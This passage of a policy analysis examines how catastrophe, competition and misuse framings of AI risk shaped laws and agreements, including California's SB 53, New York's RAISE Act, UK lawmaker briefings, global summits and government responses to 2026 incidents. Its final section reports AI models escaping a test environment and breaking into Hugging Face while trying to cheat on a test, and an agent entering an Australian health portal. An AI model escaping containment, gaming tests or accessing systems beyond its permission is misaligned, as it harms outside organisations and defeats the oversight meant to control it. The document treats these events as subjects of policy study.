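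This fits Kingdon's account, in which proposals stay in circulation until there is a chance to adopt them. The idea of auditing AI developers was defeated twice in California but was still available when another state wanted a law. The catastrophe frame alone doesn't explain why the idea succeeded in one state and failed in the other, since warnings of catastrophe accompanied all three bills.

New York weakened its RAISE Act much as California had weakened its bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*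 notes that the bill set a narrower liability standard than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with rules modelled on SB 53. The ban on release disappeared, and the definition of catastrophe moved to California's threshold of more than 50 people. The act takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Hochul presented the law as building on California's and making up for federal inaction. Her reasoning suggests that she chose its content partly so that two large states would have similar rules, which has little to do with how she saw the danger. (A federal law that overrode state rules could undo the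 duties in all three states.)

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American laws. It applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it is much broader than catastrophe. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These rules combine disclosure with restraint, but the Act also covers discrimination and consumer safety, so the catastrophe frame can't fully explain them.

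### Briefing parliamentarians on extinction

The American laws reveal little about how individual politicians reacted to the warnings. A British campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), gives a closer view. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its adviser Leticia García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 briefings and only their staff in the other 14. About 42% involved members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35% members of the House of Lords, and 22% members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

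She asked them to support a short statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits such as economic growth, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

Several MPs and staffers had told the campaigners that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed one by February 2026. In the American experiment, by contrast, messages about existential risk came last, though that experiment asked members of the public what would make them act. The statement may also have been easier to sign because it attributes the warning to experts. A peer who trusted Nobel laureates could support it without having her own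 opinion about extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) recommends starting with the experts' names, because a campaigner lacks the authority to make the claim alone.

García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI before the briefings, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. The briefings therefore taught them about AI as well as framing it, and we can't tell from the signatures whether the teaching or the framing mattered more.

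The politicians often doubted that they could do anything useful. One interrupted to ask what they could do, because otherwise they would just go home "very aware". Another assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. Others pointed out that governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. These remarks fit Jacobs's point about doubts over whether a policy will work. In response, García Martínez started raising practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

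She also found that superintelligence could feel distant compared with a constituency problem such as a poor bus service. By early 2026, she thought the speed of AI development was making it feel more immediate. Sexualised deepfakes had also led some parliamentarians to question whether existing laws were adequate and to look into AI more deeply. If she is right, concern about a present harm brought them closer to seeing AI risk as catastrophe, rather than competing with that view for attention. This is only a campaigner's impression, but it concerns the group that the headline experiments left out.

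Voters' concern also mattered, at least as reassurance for parliamentarians. García Martínez writes that parliamentarians engage more readily with a subject when their constituents seem to care about it. She showed them newspaper articles, which they often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. Emails from constituents had a smaller effect. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which led to an estimated five to ten of the 125 signatures collected by May 2026.

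### From signatures to bills

The campaign's supporters have proposed stronger measures than the statement asked for. After two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's help. A cross-party group of MPs put it forward on 18 March. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, for instance one likely to cause severe, large-scale harm to human life. It would also require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. (ControlAI has also supported an American bill with shutdown powers, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.)

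Like the automatic unemployment benefits in Senator Wyden's bill, a shutdown power costs little until something goes wrong. But it becomes a long-term safeguard only if the government also pays for people who can recognise an emergency and know which machines to switch off.

Sobel later introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a separate bill that ControlAI had written. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by getting around or disabling human authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. As a private member's bill without government backing, it has little chance of becoming law.

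More than 100 parliamentarians signed a statement calling for binding regulation, but they don't necessarily support this ban. Such regulation could be much closer to SB 53. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the March amendment, compared with roughly 46 who had signed the statement by May.

The campaign has also changed how it describes its support. In early 2025, García Martínez stressed that signatories had acknowledged an extinction risk. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* describes them as lawmakers "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat". Both descriptions fit the statement from the start. In July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers supported formal recognition of that threat.

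Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads this effort, told Ahmed that success would mean such recognition, guardrails and serious investment in British AI. The security label could help the campaign reach ministries with money and staff, as it may have helped the UK's AI Security Institute. But it could also lead those ministries to spend more on building AI than on restraining it.

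### How unusual was the campaign?

An evaluation by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and most efficient of the nine. According to the evaluation, ControlAI gained 125 signatories in 16 months, or about 94 a year, with roughly three staff dealing with parliament. Of the politicians who met ControlAI and hadn't already supported it, nearly half signed.

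The table gives the four campaigns that are easiest to compare. The rates for MPs alone are calculations from the evaluation's figures.

| Campaign | Signatories | All lawmakers per year | MPs per year | Parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | 94 | About 35 | About 3 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 in about 12 months | 87 | 87 | 3 to 5 |
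| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10 to 20 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 in about 5.5 years | 45 | About 35 | 1 to 2 |

ControlAI looks less exceptional when only MPs are counted, because about half of its Westminster supporters sit in the House of Lords and another 32 supporters belong to devolved legislatures. By that count, it recruited about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. It is also unclear whether ControlAI was more efficient. It gained about 31 supporters a year per parliamentary staff member, while Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45, depending on whether it had two such staff or one.

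But the other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. The People's Pledge had Labour insiders, a sympathetic press and, within ten days, Boris Johnson's signature. Zero Hour began after parliament had already declared a climate emergency. The evaluation found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI started. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which is also easier than endorsing controversial regulation. Getting 125 politicians to endorse such regulation in 16 months is still impressive.

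The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The evaluators disclose all this and acknowledge that some parliamentarians might have reached similar views anyway. They chose well-known, relatively successful campaigns for comparison, which if anything puts ControlAI at a disadvantage.

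The evaluation can't show how much framing mattered, because the other campaigns dealt with different subjects. Nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed a statement about AI fraud or job losses after meeting the same people. There was also no control group, and those who accepted a meeting were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the invitation. ControlAI could test the effect of framing fairly easily by choosing at random which danger each of its next 200 briefings describes.

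The signatories also have limited power over what the government does. ControlAI mainly approached backbenchers and had about one recorded meeting with ministers between late 2024 and late 2025, while the AI industry had at least 530. The evaluators warn that these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that ministers, who could most easily introduce binding rules, heard about extinction much less often than the signatories did.

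### Lasting safeguards or just paperwork?

The catastrophe frame might produce the most durable safeguards, because a danger that may be years away seems to call for rules that last. The American state laws offer some support for this, since they impose recurring duties with no end date, some of which legislators wrote years before they would take effect. But SB 53 began to apply only in 2026, too recently to show whether it will last. The misuse frame has a longer record, including BioShield's ten-year reserve.

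A law can also stay in force while becoming less useful. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the computing threshold every year, with the new board's approval. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the law could stay in force for decades but miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

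A less flattering view, that warnings of catastrophe produce statements and disclosure rules but no restraint, is only partly right. It describes the laws signed in California and New York fairly well, apart from the limits that companies write into their own safety plans. But large majorities in both houses of California's legislature had earlier voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and New York's legislature had passed a similar ban. In both states, the ban disappeared only once the governor became involved.

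The framing of AI risk as catastrophe changed little while the duties became lighter, so it can't explain that change. Opposition from companies and the governors' wish to protect a valuable industry are more likely reasons. The lighter approach also attracted wider support, and a version of SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0. Warnings of catastrophe may have been enough to get a bill onto the agenda, but its costs to the industry may have determined how much of it became law.

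## What happens when frames compete?

When members of the public hear equally strong arguments for and against a policy, the arguments tend to cancel out. A common argument against AI safeguards is that they would let a rival get ahead. This competition frame became more prominent at international summits and in Washington between 2023 and 2026. New governments also took office and commercial interests gained influence during that period, so it is hard to tell how much difference the frame itself made.

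### Hearing both sides

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on competing frames in 2007. They asked students and other adults about a plan to limit urban growth and a hate group's request to hold a rally. They randomly assigned participants to read one argument, several on the same side, or a mix from both sides. Other people had already rated the strength of the arguments.

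People who read a strong argument on each side ended up, on average, with roughly the same opinions as people who read none. A strong argument usually influenced opinions more than a weak one that appeared twice. A weak argument could backfire when people read it next to a strong opposing one.

Average support for a plan can stay the same even when many people change their views. People who hear both sides can choose the argument that suits their values, so some may move towards the plan while others move away from it. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman presented opposing messages weeks apart. The more recent message usually had more influence, except among people who had formed a firm opinion after the first. A legislator who hears about extinction in March and Chinese chips in June might therefore be more influenced by the argument about chips when she votes in July.

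None of the participants were policymakers, who have advisers to remind them of arguments they heard earlier. The email experiment with state legislators doesn't show how policymakers respond to competing frames, because each office received only one frame, either competition or ethics.

The experiments also set arguments for a policy against arguments for rejecting it, but most AI frames don't oppose each other in this way. A minister can worry about fraud, layoffs and loss of control at once, and want to regulate AI for all three reasons. Frames are more likely to cancel each other out when one of these worries is set against the competition frame.

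### The cost of falling behind

A politician can use the competition frame to oppose a safeguard without denying that AI could cause a catastrophe. She only has to argue that the safeguard has greater drawbacks than its supporters admit.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a safeguard that cost 5 was worth 2.7 to a patient minister, and a fix that cost 1 was worth 1.7. Suppose an adviser persuades her that the safeguard would also slow the country's AI companies, at a further cost of 3, which reduces its worth to −0.3. If the fix is a takedown rule that doesn't slow AI development, it is still worth 1.7, so she switches to the fix even though her patience and her beliefs about the danger haven't changed.

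The competition frame can still encourage governments to plan far ahead. A power station for data centres takes years to build and may run for decades, though it isn't a safeguard against AI's harms. The frame can also support safeguards that protect a country's lead. For example, a government that fears a rival has good reason to make its companies guard their models against theft.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

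The British government held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Title | Who endorsed the main declaration | What it offered on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A plan to study them together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Support for AI safety institutes |
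| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | A mention of earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Nothing specific |

Several frames were present from the start. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It also mentions bias and privacy, and calls for regulation that supports innovation.

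At the Seoul summit, governments treated innovation, inclusivity and safety as equal goals, and the safety commitments still became more precise. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) includes a separate statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. The ministers said severe risks include AI that helps non-state actors make biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. They also planned to propose thresholds for such risks before the Paris summit. According to the UK government, 16 companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

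The companies partly kept their promise. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks shortly before the Paris summit, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined that month. But each company set its own thresholds, and the Paris statement did not include the governments' shared thresholds. California and New York later required the largest developers to have safety plans, so this part of the Seoul agenda made more progress in state legislatures than at the summits.

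By 2026, the language had changed. The text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". Governments wrote instead about access, skills, growth and "secure and trusted AI". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies voluntarily committed to testing their systems in more languages and publishing anonymised data on how people use them. Policymakers could use this data to study AI's effects on jobs. It could become more useful each year if companies keep publishing it, much like the layoff reports that New York's legislature wants from employers.

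A declaration shows what governments agreed to say, which may differ from what worried them. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people at the New Delhi summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". None of these topics appeared in the official outcome.

### Who changed the subject?

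Donald Trump's return to office seems an obvious explanation for the shift from governance to commerce. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Some policymakers told Nolan that the shift began there.

Part of the shift seems to have begun earlier. The Seoul declaration of May 2024 already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". Joe Biden was still president and Rishi Sunak still prime minister, so the later changes of government in the US and UK cannot explain why "safety" was dropped from the title. The change of host is a better explanation, because each host wanted something different from its summit. France had AI companies to promote, such as Mistral. India wanted investment, and its electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years.

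The change of government in Washington better explains why the US did not sign in Paris. The UK didn't sign either, but it complained partly that the text did too little about national security. The US wanted less talk of danger while the UK wanted more about threats to national security, so a count of signatures would hide their disagreement.

In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes new American programmes to support this, including export finance for chips, cloud services and models. A government that wants to sell AI abroad has an interest in presenting slow adoption as the danger. The frame and the commercial interest both supported the American position, so it is impossible to tell from the summit which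 mattered more.

The number of endorsers is also a poor measure of agreement, because governments can endorse a text without concrete commitments even if they agree on little. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 endorsers, about three times as many as at Bletchley Park, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the text contained no such commitments.

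### Washington changes course

American federal policy changed faster than the summits did.

| Step | How officials presented AI | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Safety, civil rights, jobs and competition together | ChatGPT had appeared 11 months earlier |
| Trump's revocation, January 2025 | Biden's rules as a barrier to American leadership | A new president, whose party had promised repeal |
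| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A race America must win | Stronger Chinese models and heavy spending on data centres |
| Attempts to override state laws, from May 2025 | State rules as a patchwork that slows companies | More state AI bills, and lobbying against them |

Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised this in its platform the previous July, saying that the order hindered innovation. Voters had replaced the officials who wrote the order with people who already thought competition mattered more, so the revocation is weak evidence that the competition frame changes policymakers' minds.

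The Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, came six months into the same presidency, so a change of government can't explain everything in it. The plan called for faster data centre permits and more exports of American AI. It also kept some of the earlier safety work, including tests of advanced models for national security risks, research on controlling AI systems, and screening of DNA orders. The US AI Safety Institute, which would do much of the testing, had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a month earlier.

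Officials dropped much of Biden's work on civil rights and discrimination but kept safeguards that they could present as serving national strength. The competition frame may have protected these safeguards, or officials may have thought them useful and then described them in terms of competition. Either way, advocates of a safeguard had reason to explain how it would help America compete.

The dispute over state AI laws shows the limits of framing AI as a race with China. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state and local AI regulation for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't beat China while obeying 50 sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that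 kept them.

Under the same president, the same frame led to a heavy defeat in the Senate in July and an executive order in December. The outcomes differed mainly because a president can sign an order alone, while the Senate includes members with many reasons to protect state laws. But an executive order can't repeal those laws, so the White House still needed the courts or Congress.

Trump's order also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules except those on child safety. Rules protecting children from harm voters can already see were evidently harder to present as an obstacle in the AI race than rules about future catastrophes.

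### Does party decide which frame wins?

Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff surveyed state legislators in the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and found that party mattered less than one might expect. They invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices (about 2%) responded, from 44 states but not California.

Overall, 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to deal with. The parties disagreed more about what to do, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight.

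With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, the survey could easily have missed a 10-point gap. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is unlikely to be due to chance. The parties therefore clearly differed over the remedy, and they may also have differed somewhat over the problem.

The parties also differed over police use of AI. About half of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought its risks outweighed its benefits. For job automation, the figures were 30% and 18%, a gap that could be due to chance.

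Jacobson and the Schiffs also studied four state debates that led to laws. They suggest that competing definitions of the problem may trigger partisan division, as may the choice of policy tool, the groups that take part, and the existing policy area to which legislators link AI.

In 2019, Idaho Republican Greg Chaney proposed a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release people before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents called this speculative, so supporters began to stress that nobody could see how the software worked. Chaney agreed to amend the bill so that it no longer required proof that the software was free of bias and required only that the public be able to inspect it. The amended bill passed unanimously.

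The new frame may have won votes, but the amendment also removed the bill's most demanding requirement, and legislators may have cared more about that. A trade group for bail insurers had also helped draft the bill, and its members would lose business if judges used the software to release more people without bail.

In 2019, Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. The amendment focused more on bias than the original law did, but it also created more work for employers.

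In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines, with insurance associations on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes, even though it was stronger. Six academics had supported it, and the police and other users of the technology were divided. The researchers included only bills that became law, so they couldn't measure how often party disputes kept a bill from passing.

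### Sorting Congress into camps

In 2026, Anusha Mathur of the American news outlet NOTUS tried to record how every member of Congress viewed AI. She searched for public statements and bills, then classified members as generally critical, generally positive or mixed. She found enough material for 256 members, a little under half of Congress. She also emailed every member to check her classifications, interviewed ten and received statements from 38 more.

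Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed positive about AI, while nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed critical. Fewer than 15% of each party held the opposite view. Many Republicans used the competition frame, saying that America had to keep up with China.

Mathur acknowledges that her method was subjective. It also mixed members' views of AI with the policies they supported, because she usually classified members as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards. A senator who was enthusiastic about AI but wanted safety tests could therefore count as a critic. If Democrats simply favour more regulation, as the state legislators did, this method would overstate how far apart the parties are in their views of AI.

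The classifications also depended on how members wanted to appear. After Mathur's emails, Democratic staff objected to the word "critical", and she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". Without those changes, about two thirds of Democrats would have been classified as critical. Some Democrats also worry about China. An expert Mathur interviewed pointed to the AI industry's election spending.

The two studies asked different questions about different legislatures, so they can't show that party divisions grew, but members of Congress describe such a change. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat who entered Congress in 2023, told Mathur that much of the early cooperation had stopped, and he partly blamed the president's hands-off approach. If he is right, Republicans may have accepted the competition frame because their leader used it. But many already preferred light regulation, so the frame may only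 have given them another reason for that preference.

### A wider coalition or separate fixes?

An advocate could try to avoid these divisions by combining frames. An incident-reporting law, for instance, could appeal to a legislator who fears hackers, another who worries about unfair dismissals and a third who fears loss of control. But each of them might accept a smaller measure and lose interest in the law.

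Suppose each legislator values the reporting law at 3 and gives the complaints she expects from companies a weight of 1.5. She supports the law. But if she first wins a quick fix for the harm she cares about most, the law would add only 1, which is less than 1.5, so she drops it. If all three legislators do the same, they get three fixes and no safeguard. An advocate could avoid this by putting the fixes and the safeguard in one bill, though a long bill gives opponents more to attack.

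Congress has produced something like this result. In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 AI recommendations, according to NOTUS. Few AI measures have become law since. The most prominent is the TAKE IT DOWN Act on nonconsensual intimate images, which the House passed 409 to 2. But senators had introduced that bill before the task force reported, and Congress struggles to pass laws on most subjects. Nobody has shown that the act reduced members' interest in broader safeguards.

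Schiff and his co-authors describe a related problem they call "pseudo-consensus". Both parties may support a mild rule, such as the Illinois duty to notify job applicants, for incompatible reasons. Democrats may see it as a first step towards stronger regulation, while Republicans may see it as a way to avoid stronger regulation. The Illinois rule did lead to a further measure, the reporting amendment, which passed despite some Republican opposition. So a quick measure doesn't always end the demand for more regulation, though some of its original supporters may oppose going further.

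Coalitions whose members have different goals can block a law more easily than they can write one. The senators who rejected the ban on state AI rules included Republicans who wanted to protect children, musicians or their states' authority, and Democrats who wanted stricter regulation of technology companies. They could vote together because they only had to agree to reject the ban.

In 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill that combines national safety guidelines, which appeal to people worried about AI's dangers, with a ban on state regulation of AI developers, which appeals to people worried about falling behind. The bill could win support from both groups and still weaken long-term safeguards if the guidelines require less than the state laws they replace.

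## Does urgency lengthen or shorten the planning horizon?

Within days of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026, members of the US Congress proposed standing powers and duties. By early December, none of the bills had become law, and the White House had settled for a voluntary agreement. Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon can also make its dangers seem urgent, but nobody appears to have tested whether an earlier predicted date changes which policies people prefer.

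### What a disaster can change

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland describes "focusing events". These are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and they affect a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of them at almost the same time, so it is hard for the officials and companies who usually manage a subject to keep their critics out of the discussion.

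A focusing event can lead to a long-term safeguard. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on an oil spill law, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws. Seventeen months after the spill, Congress passed a law that, among other things, phased out single-hulled tankers over 25 years.

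Some disasters lead mainly to repairs. Birkland found that scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for safer buildings, while hurricanes had fewer such advocates, and Congress mostly debated relief after them. Politicians also have a reason to prefer relief, since voters have rewarded it more than preparedness.

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm about a problem tends to fade once people realise what solving it would cost, so advocates may not have long to act. But he also noted that agencies founded during the alarm usually survive it. A few months of urgency could therefore produce decades of protection if somebody has a suitable proposal ready.

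### The 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that they were trying to cheat on a test. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that an August review found hundreds of agents had taken part, and that members of Congress complained that OpenAI had not noticed for a week. A month before that breach, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. OpenAI learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

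These incidents fit Birkland's definition only partly. They were new and suggested that worse could happen, but they caused no visible physical damage. The Australian public also heard about the Medicare breach three months late. OpenAI had told the government through a public email inbox, a week after the deputy prime minister met its chief executive, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

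People also disagreed about how to interpret the Hugging Face breach. Some saw a machine out of control, while others gave Thubron's readers a less alarming explanation, that it was sloppy engineering or even a publicity stunt. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that most people were treating the breach as a "giant oopsie" that needed no new laws.

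### How governments responded

The table lists the main responses up to early December 2026. The delay for American responses and the US-China channel starts from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The delay for Australian responses starts in September, when the government announced the Medicare breach.

| Response | Frame officials used | Delay | Does it bind companies? | How long it is meant to last |
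|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Catastrophe | 2 days | If passed | Standing power |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Catastrophe | 2 days, after an earlier draft | If passed | Standing duties |
| Senate inquiry and hearing | Unsafe products | 7 to 10 weeks | No | Temporary |
| FTC inquiry | AI safety in general | Began before the disclosure | Could lead to enforcement | Temporary |
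| US-China incident channel | A risk the rivals share | 9 weeks | No | Standing channel |
| White House accord | Misuse and loss of control, for companies to police | 10 weeks | No | No end date announced |
| Super Intelligence Force | Law enforcement and competition | 11 weeks | No | 120 days to report |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate bill) | Crime and unsafe products | 11 weeks | If passed | Standing liability |
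| House AI safety caucus | Misuse, catastrophe and competition | 17 weeks | No | Standing group |
| Australian parliamentary hearing | Protecting national data | About a month | No | Committee wants a permanent inquiry |
| Australian regulator | Law catching up with technology | About two months | If parliament passes the law | Standing body |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, Lieu warns that AI systems "can go rogue" and cause catastrophic harm. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents, and ignoring an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

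The FRONTIER Act, which appeared on the same day, would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Like the shutdown bill, it looks much more like a long-term safeguard than a quick fix, so urgency did not make either proposal short-sighted.

But a law like this takes more than two days to draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces the FRONTIER Act to a 269-page draft that its sponsors released on 4 June. Moran also had a reporting bill before the disclosure. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a duty to report dangers, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, to the Commerce Department within seven days. The breach made existing proposals more topical, much as Kingdon would predict, but it can't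 explain why their sponsors had already been thinking years ahead.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy treated the same incidents as crimes. Their bill, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, would extend an existing hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers could also face prosecution if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Courts would usually act after the damage, while Lieu's bill would let officials intervene during an emergency. The two frames come with different remedies, but both could last for decades.

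The White House chose self-policing when six technology companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, set up internal teams to check those controls, and submit to outside audits. In December, they accepted deadlines for some of these commitments, agreeing to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

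Those deadlines are short, but audits and monitoring teams are meant to reduce harm for years, and companies have to pay for them upfront. The accord would therefore pass the three-property test for a long-term safeguard if the companies kept to it. But they can legally leave, and a company is most likely to want to when the audits become expensive or embarrassing.

The administration may yet go further. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) His group is considering mandatory incident reports and has until about 1 February to make recommendations. The Justice Department's task force, set up in November, frames AI risk as misuse. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches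 ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, it will protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters, which would not cover an agent that breaks into a website on its own.

The agreement with China is the hardest to assess. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what counts as an incident and who will answer on each side. When the presidents met again in November, they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included this commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

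Australia went furthest towards binding rules. In October, a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee then recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and setting up a permanent inquiry to monitor AI. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. He promised a regulator that could test models and fine companies, with legislation to follow in 2027.

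Albanese told reporters that the review's recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government "consider" it. A promise made while a breach is in the news can be weakened considerably before it becomes law.

### Did the frames make a difference?

By early December, none of the responses in the table had created a new binding duty for AI companies. Officials quickly proposed long-term safeguards, but the measures they could put into practice quickly were voluntary or temporary. This describes the first five months better than saying that urgency led to either lasting reform or quick repairs.

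The table doesn't show that the frames caused the differences between the responses. A senator who investigates large companies will tend to see an unsafe product, and a justice department will tend to see a crime, whatever happened at Hugging Face. Australia and the United States also differ in more than their frames. Australia would mainly be regulating foreign companies, while the White House would be regulating an industry it wants to lead the world.

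Some of these actions may not have been prompted by the incidents. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Australia's parliament set up its committee in August, a month before it could have known about the Medicare incident. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators began negotiating a bipartisan safety bill mainly because a worried Anthropic researcher had resigned.

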